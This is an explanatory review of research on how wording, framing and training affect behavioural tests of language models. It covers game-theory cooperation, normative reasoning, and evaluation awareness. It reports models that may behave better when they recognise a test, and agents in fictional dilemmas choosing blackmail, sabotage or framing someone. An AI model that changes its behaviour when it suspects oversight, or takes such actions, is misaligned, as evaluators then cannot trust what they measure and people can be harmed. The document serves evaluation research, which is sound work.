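Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 5 points, and if both defect, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 2. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but two defectors end up with less than two cooperators. Game theorists call this the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Here are three ways to present it:

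| | Business deal | Quarrel between friends | Bare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two firms with a joint project | Two friends who have fallen out | Player 1 and Player 2 |
| Cooperate | Pay a full share of the costs | Apologise | Action A |
| Defect | Hold money back | Wait for the other to apologise | Action B |

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, count two presentations as equivalent if relabelling the actions leaves every payoff unchanged. Let *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*₁, *a*₂) be player *i*'s payoff when the players choose *a*₁ and *a*₂, and let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ translate the actions into story *f*. Then

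*u*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*f*</sup>(ℓ₁(*a*₁), ℓ₂(*a*₂)) = *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*₁, *a*₂).

The Blocksworld vocabularies correspond in a similar way, except that the mapping there preserves the results of actions instead of payoffs.

The points in the example come from an experiment by Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*. They placed three models in five settings, including a meeting between two chief executives and a talk between friends, and ran each combination of game and setting 300 times. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read these approximate rates of cooperation off the published charts:

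| Business → friends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift, or Chicken (mutual defection is worst) | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt (cooperating alone is worst) | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight (cooperating always pays more) | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated when it played as a chief executive but cooperated in 296 of 300 games when it played as a friend. Its overall cooperation rate would be about 10% if it played nine in ten games as a chief executive and the rest as a friend, and 49% if it played equal numbers of each.

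The two stories differed in their stated goals as well as their settings. The prompts, printed in the preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), told the chief executive to seek the largest profit and the friend to do what was best for the friendship. The points were supposed to measure each of these goals, so a strict reader would defect in both stories. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it treated the friendship as something extra, which "would carry weight beyond this interaction", a sensible reading of an ambiguous prompt. GPT-4 played much the same way in most of the other settings, so the effect in this pair of stories is unusually large.

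Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues score robustness from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical choices in both stories. After they shrank the differences by 30% as a precaution, GPT-3.5 scored 0.97 and GPT-4 scored 0.65. GPT-3.5 scored higher only because it seldom cooperated in either story, even when cooperating always gave the higher payoff. A model that fails both versions of a test has a small score gap for a similar reason.

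### Removing the story

A newer benchmark includes the bare version. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each with the structure of a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The researchers also presented each game as a table of payoffs with the options "Action A" and "Action B". The next table shows how often two copies of a model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff:

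| Story → bare payoffs | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% → 0% | 92% → 94% | 70% → 90% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% → 0% | 90% → 92% | 72% → 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% → 0% | 91% → 94% | 31% → 40% |
| GPT-4o | 79% → 29% | 88% → 92% | 72% → 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% → 8% | 87% → 82% | 84% → 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% → 0% | 91% → 93% | 85% → 88% |

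Of the 14 models tested both with and without the story, 12 never reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the story was removed. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, most models behaved much the same in both versions. The story therefore seems to matter most where the payoffs alone favour defection.

A story about weapons involves people who are not players, such as civilians whom a malfunctioning drone might kill. The bare payoffs leave these people out, so Opus's 0% does not show that it would be indifferent to an arms race. Still, an evaluator who used only the bare games would badly misjudge how Opus acts in the stories, and vice versa.

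Cobben and colleagues also tried an intermediate version, which kept the story and added the numbers. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, this lowered the rate of the best joint outcome by 10.6 percentage points on average. It hardly affected Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so Sonnet's drop to zero was probably caused by removing the story rather than adding the numbers.

Recall could also explain the zeros. A bare payoff table looks like a textbook exercise, and the textbook answer to a single Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to name the type of game, GPT-5.1 was right 96.5% of the time. Removing the story may therefore make a standard answer easier to recall, although renaming is normally meant to make recall harder.

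Numbers can also affect behaviour in ways theory does not predict. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all payoffs by a constant changed how often five commercial models cooperated, often in opposite directions. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

Some behaviours are less sensitive to wording. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models decided how many tokens to put into a shared fund. Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 18.7 out of 20 under technical instructions and 18.8 when a story replaced them, though the researchers ran the story version only once. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' typical behaviour was stable across robustness checks.

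### Familiar and unfamiliar obligations

Evaluators may also want to know whether a model applies a rule or merely recognises a case in which everybody knows the right answer. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with inferences about obligation and permission. For example, if an action is not obligatory, it follows that one may leave it undone. They filled such patterns with three kinds of content:

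- Common-sense: it is not obligatory to eat breakfast.
- Contrary to common sense: it is not obligatory to care for your children.
- Nonsense: it is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet.

These are the percentages of correct judgements when the models answered directly:

| | Common-sense | Nonsense | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 87.3 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 81.4 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
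| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0 | 60.0 | 72.7 |
| Phi-4 | 88.0 | 84.1 | 75.9 |

The paper almost certainly swaps Phi-4's common-sense and contrary scores by mistake. It prints them in the reverse of the order in the table above and describes the model as an exception. The other models' percentages imply that there were 200 common-sense problems and 220 of each other type. A score of 88.0% is possible with 200 problems but not with 220, and only the order in the table matches Phi-4's overall score of 82.5%. All five models therefore did better on common-sense content than on contrary content, as belief bias would predict.

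GPT-4o's score of 87.3% on nonsense content suggests that it could usually apply the logical rule without a familiar case. Its lower score on content that contradicts familiar norms suggests that those norms can interfere with its reasoning. A test that used only common-sense cases would not reveal this interference.

The same distinction applies to a model that must follow a shop's returns policy. If the policy is the usual one, correct answers may come from knowledge of how shops work. Evaluators can also test an invented policy about invented goods and a policy that harmlessly contradicts custom, such as accepting returns of opened boxes but not sealed ones. Moral content makes failures harder to interpret, because a model that fails on the premise about children may be objecting to it. Objecting is an error in a logic test, but a developer might want the model to do so in a conversation.

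The order of difficulty also varied between tasks. On syllogisms about obligations, GPT-4o scored lowest on nonsense content (73.1%), and Llama 3.1 8B did better on contrary content than on common-sense content. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and the syllogisms tested whether models could judge what follows from an obligation, not whether they would act on it.

### When a model recognises the test

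*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

Neutral wording can remove cues. Lorè and Heydari labelled the actions "C" and "D", game theorists' usual abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect". *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) instead used blue and yellow, so that the labels would not reveal which game it was.

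Abstract wording can add cues that a scenario is a test, because few real users call themselves "Player 1" or describe their problem in random strings. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts a model's remark that a scenario seems artificial as a sign of evaluation awareness. The task itself can also provide cues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not do yet. A model given such work could reasonably suspect a test, even if the wording were natural.

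A change in awareness can look like an effect of content. Let *q* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, *r*₁ the rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *r*₀ the rate in the others. The overall rate is

(1 − *q*)*r*₀ + *q* *r*₁.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it does not recognise the test and never when it does. If it recognises 10% of tests in the original wording and 60% in an abstract one, the measured misbehaviour rates are 18% and 8%. The model appears safer with the abstract wording only because it recognises the test more often.

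Evaluators usually look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning. Cobben and colleagues used another model as the judge and found it in an average of 0.34% of the samples they checked. Such rates depend on how awareness is defined. Their judge looked for models that recognised the test and changed their behaviour to pass it, whereas *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives an awareness score of at least 7 out of 10 to a model that explains, unprompted, that it is in a fictional scenario.

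A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Heidari and colleagues gave six models 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gave a direction, much like the one for validity in the syllogism study. Given a real conversation and a question from an honesty test, the direction at the best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

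Counts from transcripts are therefore best treated as lower bounds. The internal evidence is also inconclusive, because the direction may partly track differences in topic and style between real conversations and test questions. The direction was also little better than a random one at predicting which responses would mention a test. But pushing activations towards the evaluation side made Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models mention being tested more often, so the direction has some connection with awareness.

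### Auditing the wording and the transcripts

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) shows how to check a test for unwanted cues. In its test, an agent has several groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at a time. Partway through, a different group becomes the reliable one without notice, and the agent has to discover this from failed calls.

A program scanned every user message for words that might point to one group and checked the tool descriptions for comparisons and other hints. Ye then searched the models' reasoning for words associated with benchmarks, experiments and artificial settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never explicitly mentioned a test in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and MiMo-V2.5 did so in 37 of 44,240.

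The mentions appeared in less than 0.1% of MiMo's pieces, but in 8 of its 273 episodes, or about 3%. The episode is probably the better unit, since an agent that recognises a test once may act on that knowledge for the rest of the session. A search for particular words also misses other phrasings and anything the model does not write down.

Wording can pass this audit and still change agents' behaviour. In another experiment, Ye described the tool groups either as rival providers or as complementary parts of one service, without revealing which group worked. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents used fewer groups per turn when the groups were described as rivals. With five cloud-storage groups, GPT-5.5 used all five when they were described as complementary and about one when they were described as rivals. The change was reasonable, because complementary services each supply something different,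 and the tools' outputs also differed to match the descriptions. A neutral test must therefore avoid suggesting either an answer or a strategy.

Ye's test also shows how easy it is to mistake a tendency for a lack of ability. Ye scored agents from 0 to 1 on how consistently they used the reliable group. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 at first and 0.86 after Ye told it to keep using whatever had last worked and to switch after a failure. The same advice raised MiMo's score only from 0.13 to 0.15.

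### Training on cases like the test

Developers can improve a model's results on a behavioural test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers trained it further on different sets of examples:

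| Additional training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | About 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on cases similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Another set of training examples resembled the test much less, because in them a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on these examples matched the best result on the test with 28 times less text, and the resulting model did best on the audits.

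The difference between test and audit results resembles a score gap. Training on similar dilemmas, like contamination with close copies of test items, can improve results on familiar cases without changing the general tendency the test is supposed to measure. But the audits used different measures and were not altered versions of the same dilemmas, so their results cannot be subtracted from the test results as scores on paired items can.

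Renaming the people and companies in the dilemmas would probably not have exposed the problem. The training examples already varied such details, so a renamed test would still have resembled them. The advice examples changed the AI's role as well as the names. A test of whether good behaviour generalises also needs changes that large.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved substantially more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a different name detaches the model from the character that safety training had shaped, so it continues the scenario as a dramatic story. Replacing "Claude" with a neutral label would therefore change the behaviour under test. Evaluators should try several names, especially if customers will rename the assistant.

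### Where direct evidence is missing

No published experiment appears to alter a set of behavioural tests step by step and measure both misbehaviour and evaluation awareness at each step. Cobben and colleagues come closest, but they go straight from a story with numbers to bare payoffs. An intermediate version could replace the names and setting with neutral labels while still stating who would be harmed. If cooperation remained high in that version, the consequences would explain the models' choices better than the familiar setting does.

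No one seems to have tested whether training like that of Kutasov and colleagues makes a model respond differently to paired versions of the same dilemma. Researchers could write several versions of each dilemma, some with new names and others with a new role for the AI, and test the model on all of them before and after training. For dangerous capabilities, researchers lack evidence on whether scores on altered versions predict success on new problems better than ordinary scores do.
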